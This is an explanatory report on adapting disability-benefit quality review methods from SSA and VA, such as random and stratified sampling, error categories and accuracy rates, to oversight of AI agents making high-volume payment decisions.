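# Applying Disability Adjudication Quality Assurance to High-Volume AI Agent Decisions

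## How disability agencies check their own decisions, and what an AI agent's decision is

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to people whose medical condition keeps them from working. Using SSA figures from 2015, the legal scholar Jon Dubin put its caseload at nearly three million new claims and more than four million decisions a year. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a similar operation for veterans. No supervisor can read that many files, so both agencies re-examine a selection of decided cases, record the mistakes and use the results to assess and improve the operation as a whole.

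Agencies call this quality assurance or quality review. It differs from an appeal, in which a person who lost asks for a new decision in their own case. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, likewise says that quality assurance systems are not primarily concerned with correcting errors in individual cases (ACUS, 2021).

Companies and public bodies have begun to hand repetitive decisions to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take actions or make decisions over several steps with little human involvement. An agent can decide cases faster than any human staff can check them, so the people responsible for it face the disability agencies' old problem on a larger scale. Whether the agencies' methods still work at that scale depends on how they check decisions.

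### The path of one claim

When a warehouse worker with a damaged back applies for benefits, the file goes first to a state agency, which decides claims for SSA under federal rules. An examiner there collects the medical evidence and allows or denies the claim. If the claim is denied, the worker can ask for reconsideration, and the state agency decides again. The worker then receives a written notice with the specific reasons for the decision and information about the right to a hearing, according to SSA's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income Appeals Process* (2025).

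An administrative law judge, an SSA adjudicator with strong legal protection against agency pressure, holds that hearing. The claimant can then appeal to the Appeals Council, the last step inside SSA, and after that to a federal court. The Council can refuse a request for review. If it accepts, it either decides the case itself or sends it back to a judge. Each internal step has a time limit, and SSA (2023) warns that a claimant who misses one may lose the right to go further.

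Quality review takes cases out of this path at two points. One is right after the state agency enters its initial or reconsidered decision. Software selects cases at that moment and sends them to a separate review staff before anyone carries out the decision, according to SSA's *Introduction to the Federal Quality Review* (2026). Some of these cases form a sample for measuring each state agency's accuracy. As SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026) notes, many more are selected because the Social Security Act requires SSA to review at least half of the awards that state agencies make to adults. A predictive model steers this selection towards the awards most likely to be wrong. At its own discretion, SSA also uses a model to select denials for review. State agencies must correct the errors that reviewers find in those denials, but the errors do not count against their accuracy score.

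Agencies treat awards and denials so differently because nobody appeals an award. Without review, a wrong award would stand, whereas the worker with the damaged back can appeal a wrong denial. The arrangement therefore depends on people in the worker's position actually appealing.

The other point comes after the judge's decision, when the Appeals Council may take up a case that nobody has appealed. It has 60 days to do so (SSA 2023). Federal courts, by contrast, review only the cases that claimants bring. The Council finds these unappealed cases partly by sampling judges' decisions at random and partly by sampling for particular issues and facts. It does not select by the judge's name or the office's location, according to *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report to ACUS by Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021). Ray used to help run the Council's operations.

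### Why agencies added statistics to hearings

In 1970 the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. The ruling took its idea of fairness from the courtroom, where notice, a hearing and a chance to present evidence are expected to reveal mistakes. The law professor Jerry Mashaw doubted that this could work for mass benefit programmes. In *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*, a study for ACUS, Mashaw (1973) examined social security disability, veterans' pensions, public assistance and several compensation schemes. He named his position "the management side of due process" in an article the next year.

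*The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer) sets out Mashaw's reasoning. Procedural safeguards exist to treat each claimant fairly and to get claims right. A hearing serves that purpose if the claimant is aggressive, knows the programme and can develop and present facts, or can get help from somebody who does. Most claimants for social benefits have neither these abilities nor that help, so a judge who waits for the parties to produce the facts will decide on whatever happens to be in the file. Agencies that must hold too many hearings also fall behind and make mistakes. Mashaw concluded that the agency, rather than the claimant, had to be responsible for accuracy. It should set standards, audit its own decisions continually and respond with training, resources or staff wherever the same failure recurs.

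On June 8, 1973, ACUS adopted *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*, which urged agencies to develop ways of measuring the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of their decisions, to apply them continuously and to use what they learned. ACUS recommended that the statistics distinguish types of case, types of issue and stages of the process, and that they identify the office responsible and, where appropriate, the individual adjudicator. They should also score the substance of a decision separately from the effort put into gathering evidence and from the regularity of the procedure. Because an error rate alone can hide unequal treatment, ACUS wanted better information on whether a claimant's money, social status or access to representation affected the result.

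The recommendation rests on Ho and colleagues' view that fairness requires a tolerable level of accuracy across all cases as well as a proper hearing in each. An agency could offer every claimant an excellent hearing but wrongly deny one claim in five, with few of the people it denies ever asking for the hearing. Each of them would have been treated fairly in the courtroom sense, but it would be odd to call the agency fair. Ho and colleagues find support for their view in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 case that still governs this area of law. It requires courts to weigh the individual's interest, the government's interest and the risk that the procedure in use will wrongly deprive somebody of a benefit. They argue that this risk is best understood as a property of the whole system.

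Judges have made little use of this scholarly reading. Marcus and colleagues show that American courts mostly continued to equate fairness with the opportunity to be heard. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw himself faulted the *Mathews* test for focusing on technique at the expense of values. In practice, quality review in benefit programmes therefore rests more on statutes, regulations and agency policy than on the Constitution.

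The practical case for it is stronger than the constitutional one. An agency seems to learn very little from correcting cases one at a time. Ho and colleagues report that by the early 2000s, SSA had learned that judges' decisions were sent back for largely the same reasons each year, and that sending them back had done little to change how judges decided. Mashaw had also argued that reviewing every case could be worse for learning than reviewing a sample, because an agency that fixes each error feels less pressure to find out what causes them.

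*How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) estimates how much greater accuracy is worth. An average disability claim was then worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide. If avoiding an error saves the full value of the claim, one percentage point of extra accuracy is worth $300 per claim, enough to justify 60% more spending on administration. Mashaw doubted this estimate because money paid to the wrong person is transferred, not lost, and many errors concern people so close to the legal line that either decision does little harm. Denying benefits to someone in a coma is a much more serious mistake than misjudging a 55-year-old with high blood pressure and a bad back. On that reasoning, reviewers should concentrate on clear errors, which are usually also the expensive ones. But Mashaw added that the public notices when similar borderline cases are decided differently and loses confidence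 in the programme, even if no single decision was plainly wrong.

### The working parts

A quality review needs a sample, a standard for what counts as an error, a reviewer, a measured error rate and feedback, in that order, because each part depends on the ones before it.

How an agency samples its decisions determines what it can learn from reviewing them. For more than 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the VA's own appeal body, drew a simple random sample of 5% of its original decisions, so each had the same chance of review. SSA uses a more complicated mix of random and model-driven selection, and the two methods help answer different questions.

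Reviewers also need a standard for what counts as a good decision. Ho and colleagues quote SSA's definition of a good decision as one that is "factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record ...", while the Board asks for an opinion that is "deficiency free". Neither definition specifies how far a reviewer should defer to the original decision-maker on a close call. Under a strict standard, reviewers find more errors, but some of these are only disagreements. SSA limits such disagreements by requiring its reviewers to use the same policies as the state examiners and follow the same sequence of steps. It also sorts errors into categories that determine what happens to the case.

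Reviewers need both expertise and independence, and Ho and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing them. Reviewers from inside the deciding office know the work but may hesitate to mark down colleagues, while outsiders are more independent but adjudicators may dismiss them as ignorant of daily caseload pressure. SSA's review offices are separate from the state agencies, and any of them can review a case from anywhere in the country. A state agency that disagrees with a finding can contest it through a formal request.

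SSA uses the reviewers' findings to estimate an accuracy rate for all cases of the same type, and judges from that rate whether a state agency's accuracy is acceptable. Reviewers send a faulty case back for correction or correct it themselves, which helps that claimant. SSA also reports the totals to its management and Congress, which can lead to new training or a clearer rule that helps future claimants. Mashaw's argument was mostly about these future claimants.

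### Actions, runs and decisions

To sample an agent's decisions, reviewers must first know what counts as one decision, which is less obvious for an agent than for a benefits office. Suppose a hypothetical company uses an AI agent to decide requests for payment. The agent makes one million decisions a month, 5% of them are wrong, and the company's human reviewers can re-decide 1,000 cases a month.

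When a request arrives, the agent opens it, looks up the customer's account, reads an attached invoice, compares it with a contract, pays or refuses, and writes a short explanation. Each of these steps is an action. A run is the whole sequence, from opening the request to finishing the work on it. The decision is the outcome that matters to somebody outside the system, here the payment or the refusal. The decision record is everything the company keeps about the decision (the evidence, the steps, the outcome and the stated reasons).

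In the example, each run produces one decision, but a real agent's run can end without a decision or produce several. Sampling runs will therefore give a different error rate from sampling decisions. Sampling individual actions will make the error rate look too low, because most of the steps in a wrong decision may be correct. The disability agencies count decisions, which is the sensible unit for an agent too.

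Actions still matter for finding where a mistake began. ACUS wanted evidence-gathering scored separately from the decision. Ho and colleagues point out that SSA judges often rely on staff to draft their decisions, so a review of the judge's work alone can miss who made the error and at what stage. The payment agent might likewise reason correctly from an invoice that its document-reading tool had garbled, and retraining the model would not fix the tool.

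In the example, human reviewers can directly correct only a small share of the agent's errors. The agent makes 50,000 wrong decisions a month, and reviewers who take their 1,000 monthly cases at random will see about 50 of them. Even if every case they opened were wrong, they would correct only 2% of the errors. Re-deciding a single month's output would take them more than 83 years. The company therefore could not follow a rule like the one Congress imposed on SSA's awards, under which reviewers check half of all approvals, unless something other than a person did the checking. The 1,000 reviews can measure the agent's errors, but reducing the errors beyond those the reviewers correct has to come from feedback.

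### How an agent differs from an adjudicator

By Ho and colleagues' count, about 1,500 SSA judges, averaging roughly 500 cases each, disposed of more than 750,000 cases in 2018. The invented agent would get through that many in about three weeks. The difference in speed matters less than the fact that the judges are different people. When one of them misreads a rule, the mistake affects some of that judge's 500 cases. An agent usually runs as many copies of one model with the same instructions, so if it misreads a rule, every copy is liable to misread it. Using one model removes much of the variation between judges that has long embarrassed SSA, though not all of it, since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. But it also produces errors in large batches of the same kind, which are easier to detect in a sample and to correct all at once, but do far more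 harm before anyone notices. ACUS advises tracing errors to the individual adjudicator, and the nearest equivalent for an agent is a particular version of the model with its particular instructions and tools.

An AI agent compares best with a human examiner on record-keeping. A claimant's file holds the evidence and the examiner's explanation, but it doesn't show which pages the examiner skimmed. An agent's operator can log every document the agent opened and every action it took, if the operator set up logging beforehand. The agent's stated reasons need more caution, because a model's explanation is also output and may not describe what actually produced the decision. Human explanations have the same weakness, but a model's explanation is easier to mistake for a log.

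Federal law also exempts administrative law judges from ordinary performance appraisal, and courts recognise a qualified right to decide cases independently. Mashaw thought in 1980 that SSA's review of hearing decisions was timid because these protections made judges too powerful for anything more intensive. Reviewers at the time noted only fairly clear errors, looked at cases too late to stop a wrong award, and did not send mistakes back to the judge who had made them. An AI agent has no such protections, so its operator can inspect all of its work, restrict the agent or switch it off.

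However, judges' independence also protects claimants from an agency that wants to save money, and an AI agent's decisions lack that protection. In 1984, in a case brought by the judges' own association, a federal court criticised an SSA review programme for its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates", meaning how often judges approved claims. If the payment company used its reviews to push the agent towards refusing more requests, the agent would have no association to sue on its behalf, and the people it refused might have no appeal.

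A judge who gets a case back may remember it, although SSA's experience with returned cases suggests that remembering does not change much. An agent typically starts each run with no knowledge of earlier ones. Correcting one of the 50 wrong decisions in the reviewers' sample therefore helps one customer but does not change the next run, unless someone adds the lesson to the agent's instructions, gives it a stored memory to consult or trains the model further. Mashaw wanted agencies to treat errors as faults in a system, and there is hardly any other way to treat an agent's errors.

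The last difference is that an agent's developer, often a different company from the one using it, can change the agent overnight by releasing a new version of the underlying model. Judges change slowly, through experience, new rules and turnover. If reviewers spend all of March establishing that 5% of an agent's decisions are wrong, and a new version takes over in April, the 5% figure applies only to the old version.

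## Drawing a sample when decisions outnumber reviewers

The payment company's reviewers can review 1,000 of the agent's one million decisions each month. How the company picks those 1,000 determines what it can learn about the other 999,000. The disability agencies pick some cases at random and others because they look suspect, and they have made some mistakes that the company could easily repeat.

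### How the agencies pick cases

The Board of Veterans' Appeals used to sample a fixed 5% of its decisions, but now sets its sample size by the precision it wants. According to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a Government Accountability Office statement to Congress, the Board wants to estimate its monthly accuracy rate to within five percentage points. It therefore reviews about 137 draft decisions a month from its older appeals process and 164 from the process that began to replace it in 2019, or about 3,600 cases a year out of roughly 100,000 decisions.

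SSA needs a separate accuracy rate for each state agency because it compares each one with a set threshold every quarter, under the federal regulation *How and when we determine whether the performance accuracy standard is met*. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's report *Disability Determination Services Disability Decisions* (2008) puts the national sample at 38,190 cases in fiscal 2006 and 33,677 in fiscal 2007, about 1.5% of initial claims. Spread evenly over 52 agencies and four quarters, that would be about 160 to 185 cases per agency per quarter. The figures are old, and SSA may not have spread the cases evenly.

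SSA also sorts cases before it draws them. The 2007 sample held nearly equal numbers of awards (16,835) and denials (16,842). This is stratified sampling, which divides cases into groups, or strata, and draws at random within each, taking a larger share of some groups if that is useful. SSA did the same with hearing decisions in fiscal 1999, drawing 70 denials and 70 approvals from each of its ten regions every month, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General. The Appeals Council's sampling by issue and facts is stratified too. According to Ho and colleagues, stratifying can fix two weaknesses of simple random sampling: reviewers spend too much time on kinds of case that rarely go wrong, and an overall error rate gives managers little to act on.

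In the 2007 results, review changed 1.4% of the sampled awards into denials but 4.5% of the sampled denials into awards, a difference that a single combined rate can hide. The SSA Office of the Inspector General had warned in *Disability Determination Services Net Accuracy Rate* (2004) that a state's combined accuracy could rise while its accuracy on denials fell, and had suggested that SSA publish separate rates for awards and denials. SSA refused, calling separate rates redundant and likely to confuse the public. The auditors seem to have had the better argument, given the threefold difference in the 2007 results.

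In targeted review, SSA's predictive model directs reviewers to awards that look doubtful. In fiscal 2006, reviewers checked 265,185 initial awards this way and changed 5,267 (2.0%) to denials. In that year's random sample, they changed 1.6% of awards to denials, so the awards the model chose were only slightly more likely to be overturned than the average award. The comparison is rough because the two reviews covered somewhat different benefits, and SSA may have a better model now. But the law requires half of all awards to be selected, so no model can be very selective.

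Targeting also determines who gains from the corrections. The 2006 programme reviewed only awards, so it could only take benefits away. In the random sample, denials were wrong far more often than awards, but the sample was small and led to only 946 corrections in claimants' favour. A company that targeted its agent's payments for review and ignored its refusals would introduce the same bias.

A sample represents only the list it is drawn from, and both VA operations have had faulty lists. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) records that the Board had to change its method to include decisions from the end of the fiscal year. GAO later found that VA's sample of regional-office decisions might under-represent claims moved between offices. VA corrected this in February 2015. A company's list of agent decisions could have similar gaps if it logs only the runs that end normally. The sample would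 then miss runs that timed out, restarted or went to a person halfway through, which probably have the most errors.

The company should also draw its sample after the agent has decided, and nothing in a request should let the agent predict that a reviewer will read it. Under SSA's *Disability Determination Services (DDS) Quality Assurance System* (2009), state agencies must finish their own checks before SSA selects the federal sample, so that nobody can fix the selected files first. Even so, when the SSA Office of the Inspector General interviewed examiners in 2008, 14% of current examiners said they put more work into developing and documenting some claims because reviewers were more likely to pick awards and certain types of case. The extra work may be good for those claims, but it makes the reviewed cases look better than the rest.

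### What 1,000 reviews can measure

Suppose the agent's true error rate is p and reviewers draw n decisions at random. They score each one 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the average score is the sample's error rate. A single score has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent scores has a variance n times smaller. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's rate and the true one:

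standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95 samples out of 100, the sample's error rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. If reviewers find 50 errors in a sample of 1,000 decisions (p = 0.05, n = 1,000), the standard error is 0.0069, and the company can report an error rate of 5% plus or minus 1.35 percentage points. In a month of one million decisions, that means between 36,500 and 63,500 wrong decisions.

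The formula omits the total number of decisions, though strictly it should include it, because reviewers never draw the same case twice and each case they open leaves slightly fewer cases unknown. The correction multiplies the margin by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the total. For a million decisions the margin stays at 1.35 points, and for one hundred thousand it is 1.34.

If the agent's volume grows tenfold, the company can estimate its error rate just as precisely with the same reviewers. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule for setting the sample size. Five per cent of a million decisions would be 50,000 reviews, fifty times what the company can manage, for a margin of 0.2 points that it probably doesn't need. For a business that makes 2,000 decisions a month, 5% would be only 100 reviews, with a margin of more than 4 points. At any volume, halving the margin takes four times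 as many reviews, because the margin shrinks with the square root of n.

The Board uses the same formula to set its sample sizes. With a margin of error of five percentage points and an assumed accuracy of 90%, the formula gives a sample of 138 decisions. For the newer appeals process, the Board assumes an accuracy of 87.5%, which gives 168, or 164 after correcting for an assumed output of 6,000 decisions a month.

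SSA's state samples are similar in size, so one quarter's result for one state is quite uncertain. Reviewers returned about 6% of cases in 2006, and at that rate a sample of 170 cases has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The regulatory threshold requires 90.6% of cases to be free of errors that would require their return. A state with a true rate of 92% would fall below that threshold by chance nearly 30% of the time in a single quarter, but only about 8% of the time in two quarters in a row. SSA's *DDS Quality Performance Support* (2025) therefore sensibly has staff look for trends across two consecutive quarters when they help a struggling office.

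Agencies have not always published enough for outsiders to do this arithmetic. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found in 2004 that SSA had no complete written description of its sampling method and reported its national accuracy rate without a margin of error, which SSA agreed to add. In 2023, the Board had no written procedure for calculating its accuracy rate and had lost some of the data, and GAO could not verify the rates for two of the four years it examined. A company that samples with software can easily avoid these problems by keeping the selection code, the list of cases drawn and every reviewer's finding.

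### Small groups and rare errors

Managers can't tell from an overall error rate of 5% what to fix, so they will want a breakdown. Suppose they divide the agent's work into twenty types of request and review 50 decisions of each type. The margin of error for each type is about 6 points. An interval of 5% plus or minus 6 points extends below zero, which is a sign that the formula fails at this sample size. An exact calculation for a type with two errors in 50 gives a range from 0.5% to almost 14%.

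A ranking of the twenty types would mostly reflect chance. If every type had a true error rate of 5%, on average one or two would show no errors and two would show a rate of 10% or more. Managers could spend a month investigating the two with the high rates and find nothing.

They would do better with fewer groups, chosen because there is some reason to expect their error rates to differ. Suppose 900,000 of the requests are routine, with 3% decided wrongly, and 100,000 involve disputed invoices, with 23% decided wrongly, for an overall error rate of 5%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 disputed invoices and measure their error rate with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If reviewers instead take 500 of each kind, that margin falls below 4 points, while the margin on the overall rate rises only from 1.35 to 1.4 points.

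The company must then weight the results. A half-and-half sample would contain about 130 errors, or 13%, because disputed invoices make up half the sample but only a tenth of all decisions. Multiplying each group's error rate by its share of all decisions (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23%) gives the overall rate of 5%.

Rare errors are harder to catch with a random sample. If once in every 10,000 decisions the agent pays a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's account, it makes 100 such payments a month. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 decisions includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or just under 10%. For a 95% chance of catching one, the company would need about 30,000 reviews, which is two and a half years' work.

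Even when reviewers find no errors in a sample, there may also be many wrong decisions outside it. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 1,000 cases is (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A month of 1,000 reviews that finds no errors is therefore still compatible with 3,000 wrong decisions in a million. The general form is the rule of three, which says that after n cases with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

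Targeted review finds much more of the fraud. Suppose half of the 100 fraudulent payments go to bank accounts that changed in the previous week, and that the agent makes 2,000 payments a month to such accounts. If reviewers check 400 of those payments, they should find about ten frauds, compared with none expected in 400 random cases. The remaining 600 reviews can stay random, which widens the margin of error from 1.35 points to about 1.7. SSA (2024) similarly has state agencies combine sample reviews with reviews of high-risk cases and special studies when they analyse their own work.

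The targeted part of the sample can't replace the random part. The company can include targeted cases in the overall rate only if it knows each decision's chance of selection and weights the case accordingly. Weighting can't account for decisions that had no chance of selection. A search for changed bank accounts won't find a misread contract, but a random draw might. An AI reviewer could check all one million decisions, but the company would also have to measure the reviewer's own mistakes.

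### When one fault spoils thousands of decisions

Reviewing another of an AI agent's decisions often provides less new information than we have assumed in our calculations so far. If the agent misreads the layout of one supplier's invoices, it will probably misread all of them, so a reviewer who has checked one learns little from the next.

This does most damage when reviewers take their cases in groups, which they have a good reason to do. Checking a payment means reading the supplier's contract, so it is quicker to pull 20 requests from each of 50 suppliers than 1,000 requests from all over. Survey statisticians measure the cost of this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

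design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases reviewed per group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors in the same group. ρ is 0 when two requests from one supplier are no more alike than two from different suppliers, and 1 when the decisions on a supplier's requests are either all correct or all wrong. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Dividing the 1,000 reviews by 2.9 gives an effective sample size of 345, so the grouped sample is only as informative as 345 cases drawn separately.

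| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin on a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.35 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | ±2.3 points |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | ±4.4 points |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | ±6.0 points |

Copies of one model should produce a higher ρ than a mix of human examiners. The company can't look up the right value, so it has to estimate ρ from its own reviews by measuring how much more error rates differ between suppliers than chance would explain.

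Reviewers can avoid the problem by drawing all 1,000 cases separately from the full month's list. The margin of 1.35 points then holds for that month even if the errors cluster, because chance alone decides which cases are sampled. The margin does not apply to forecasts for later months. Suppose the errors in April's sample come from a dozen separate faults, a few of them very common. May's error rate depends on which faults recur and which new ones appear, so the company would be basing its forecast on a dozen observed faults rather than 1,000 independent observations.

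Bunching does make the bigger faults easy to catch. A fault that spoils 5,000 decisions, or 0.5% of the month's total, has a better than 99% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000. When a reviewer recognises it, the company can search its logs for the other cases.

### Choosing cases by who decided them

If one judge keeps misapplying a rule, the quickest way to find the errors is to sample that judge's decisions, but the regulation on the Appeals Council's sampling forbids this. Ho and colleagues explain that the caution arose because Congress and the courts have pushed back hard against quality programmes that seemed to threaten judges' independence.

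Members of Congress have also asked for this kind of selection. In January 2014 the chairmen of a House committee and one of its subcommittees asked the SSA Office of the Inspector General to identify judges who had disposed of at least 700 cases and approved at least 85% in each of two fiscal years between 2007 and 2013. They then asked the office to check a sample of those judges' awards. The office initially examined 275 awards and found 31 properly processed and 216 with quality issues.

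That result is alarming but hard to interpret. The office chose these judges for their high approval rates, so the result does not describe SSA's judges in general. Without a matching sample from judges who approve fewer claims, it also does not show that these judges were unusually careless. And selecting for high approval rates would have missed any judge who denied nearly every claim.

The payment company faces no such restriction and can sample by agent version, set of instructions or tool, which is worth doing whenever one of these has just changed. If a new version handles 2% of requests, a simple random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of its decisions, too few for a useful estimate of its error rate. Setting aside 300 reviews for the new version gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points if its error rate is near 5%.

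The people affected are still at risk. Reviewing more decisions from whichever version pays out most would put pressure on one kind of outcome, as the congressional request did. Ho and colleagues add that over-sampling claims with a particular feature can also over-sample people of one gender or ethnic group, and that adjudicators may then start to treat those people differently. Engineers who tune an agent on its reviewed cases could produce the same effect without noticing.

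### What happens when volume outruns reviewers

An organisation that relies on sampling has to accept that people will never see most decisions. Many organisations would rather keep a human check on every decision, and there is now some evidence of what happens to such checks when AI raises the volume.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI tools. They measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Compared with the early-2025 baseline, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull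 requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

On those figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

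It is less clear whether the product suffered. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses many kinds of defect. They studied one company that was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its tool budget, and their review figures show a trend without proving its cause. The payment company has even less reason to be reassured by the flat reversal rate, because people often notice broken code, while a wrongly refused supplier may simply give up.

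Government offices have struggled to keep up with reviews even without AI. Ho and colleagues report that an appeals office in the US immigration service cut back supervisors' review of some draft decisions as caseloads rose, and that SSA's quality staff struggled to complete reviews under pressure to produce.

Managers at the payment company could be tempted the same way. If they ask reviewers to cover 3,000 cases a month in the time now spent on 1,000, the reported margin of error will shrink. But if the hurried reviewers miss half the errors, the company will report an error rate of 2.5%, plus or minus 0.6 points, for an agent that gets 5% of its decisions wrong.

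## Sorting errors by type and weight

The payment company's reviewers found 50 wrong decisions in a sample of 1,000. That count treats every decision as right or wrong, but reviewers also find files that lack a document they need to judge the outcome, and files where the outcome is right but the explanation makes no sense. SSA sorts such faults by how much they could change a claimant's benefits, and only the more serious ones lower the state agency's accuracy rate.

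### SSA's categories

SSA's *Explanation of Quality Review Terms* (2025) divides errors into two groups. Group I errors affect, or could affect, the basic decision to award or deny benefits, or to continue or stop them. Group II errors affect only the date a disability starts or ends. Within each group, an error is decisional if a complete file supports a different result, and a documentation error if the file lacks enough evidence to determine the result.

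Suppose a state examiner awards benefits to the warehouse worker with the damaged back. The award is a group I decisional error if complete medical records show a full recovery after eight months, because the rules require a disability that lasts twelve. Now suppose the examiner denies the claim because the worker could return to an old job as a dispatcher. This is a group I documentation error if the file does not describe that job. The denial may be right if the job was desk work, but it is probably wrong if the job included loading trucks.

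For group II, suppose the examiner correctly awards benefits but dates the disability from June, although complete hospital records put it in March. This is a decisional error, and it could cost the worker three months of benefits. If the worker did some paid work that spring and the file does not show how much, nobody can tell which date is right, so it is a documentation error.

Reviewers send all group I errors back for correction, according to SSA's *Federal Quality Review of Disability Det* (2025). They follow up after 30 days on a decisional error and usually after 60 on a documentation error, presumably to allow time to get the evidence. They normally correct a wrong start date themselves if the file is complete.

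When a fault breaks a rule but SSA does not expect it to change the outcome, SSA classifies it as a technical corrective action rather than an error. Examples in SSA's *Non-substantive Technical Corrective Actions (TCAs)* (2026) include a faulty notice to the claimant and, in a denial, an unsigned medical examination report. These faults still need correction.

One kind of technical correction involves a wrong outcome. A worker can claim under two benefit programmes, and the quality sample may include only one of the claims. If the reviewer finds a wrong outcome in the other claim, SSA's *Substantive Technical Corrective Actions (TCAs)* (2025) has the reviewer record it as a technical correction. This keeps errors in the unsampled claim out of the sample's error rate, but it also means that the total of technical corrections can include more than harmless paperwork errors.

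According to SSA's *Deficiency Citation and Support* (2026), reviewers identify every error in a file and must support each with specific evidence and published policy. Only the most significant one, the "primary" error, counts in the accuracy rate. A difference of opinion about evidence that could reasonably support either result is not an error.

### When a missing document does not matter

Sending a file back for every missing document would waste examiners' time and delay payments to claimants, so SSA has a rule called probability of reversal, set out in its *Probability of Reversal (POR) in the Quality Review Process* (2025), as revised in November 2026. The reviewer identifies the missing medical or work evidence, checks that no exception applies, and then asks whether the evidence could change the result. If certain that it could not, the reviewer treats the gap as a technical correction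 and does not send the file back, but must write down what is missing and why it makes no difference.

If the worker's file lacks a physiotherapist's notes but the surgeon's records establish the award and its dates, the reviewer can be certain of the decision and let the award proceed. The dispatcher's file goes back because it doesn't describe the job, so nobody can be certain about the denial. If the job turns out to have been desk work and the denial stands, the file still counts as a documentation error, because the examiner decided without knowing what the job involved.

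The rule never excuses a decisional error. It doesn't apply when a reconsideration decision goes even partly against the claimant and the next step is a hearing, because the judge will need a full record. It also doesn't excuse a missing or faulty rationale if the file already contains the evidence for a proper one. Only reviewers and their managers may use the rule, so a state examiner can't skip required evidence because it probably wouldn't change anything. The payment company should keep that restriction, because an agent allowed to skip documents that seem unimportant couldn't check what was in them.

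SSA's July 2025 glossary instead defines the test as whether the missing evidence is likely to reverse the decision. If a reviewer puts the chance of reversal at 20%, the gap would be a technical correction under a literal reading of the glossary but a documentation error under the revised rule. Changing one word could therefore lower a state's accuracy rate even if its examiners' work stayed the same. A company that rewrites its reviewers' instructions faces the same problem, and should have the reviewers grade one batch of decisions under both versions before it compares the new rate with the old.

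### Two accuracy rates

SSA turns these categories into two rates. Decision accuracy is the share of reviewed cases with the correct outcome. Performance accuracy is the share that reviewers do not have to return for more evidence or a different decision. *Performance accuracy standard*, the SSA regulation, explains that this makes performance accuracy the stricter measure. The regulation sets a performance accuracy target of 97%, which it pairs with a decision accuracy of 99%. It also sets a minimum performance accuracy of 90.6%, and states that fall below it risk sanctions.

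Suppose the company's 1,000 reviews turned up 43 decisions with an incomplete record, in addition to the 50 wrong ones. Decision accuracy is then 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Performance accuracy is 907 out of 1,000, or 90.7%, which is just above SSA's threshold. (With 1,000 reviews the margin of error is 1.8 points, so the true rate could easily be below it.)

The 95% figure counts all 43 incomplete records as correct. SSA's *DDS Quality Performance Standards* (2024) counts a faulty case as a decision error if correcting it changes the outcome, or if nobody corrects it within 90 days of the end of the quarter. Decision accuracy is the share of reviewed cases without such an error. If the company completed its 43 records and ten of the outcomes changed, its decision accuracy would fall to 94%. If it never completed them, all 43 would count as errors and its decision accuracy would be 90.7%,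 the same as its performance accuracy. This is a good rule to copy because the company couldn't raise its score by leaving records incomplete.

The 90.7% score combines wrong outcomes with documentation errors. An agent with 93 wrong outcomes and perfect records would score the same as one with no wrong outcomes and 93 incomplete records. At SSA's target, ten cases in 1,000 have the wrong outcome and another 20 have only a documentation error, so wrong outcomes make up a third of the errors. In the company's sample, they make up more than half. The regulation sets no separate requirement for decision accuracy alongside its 90.6% threshold, so a company that adopted the threshold alone could pass with five times as many wrong decisions as SSA's target allows.

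### Wrong payments and wrong refusals

Neither rate separates errors by who was harmed. SSA's threshold covers awards and denials together, although in 2007 its reviewers overturned denials three times as often as awards. Suppose that 30 of the company's 50 wrong decisions were payments it should have refused and 20 were refusals of money it owed. Suppose the average wrong payment costs $300, after the company recovers what it can, and the average wrong refusal costs $900, mostly to a supplier who goes without the money. These costs are invented, but any company has to choose some, because using a plain error rate means treating both mistakes as equally costly.

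An engineer then changes the agent's instructions to make it more cautious.

| | Wrong payments per 1,000 | Wrong refusals per 1,000 | Decision accuracy | Cost of errors per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 20 | 95% | $27,000 |
| After | 10 | 35 | 95.5% | $34,500 |

Accuracy has improved, but the errors cost 28% more. If the company counts only its own losses and assumes that wrong refusals cost it nothing, the cost appears to fall from $9,000 to $3,000.

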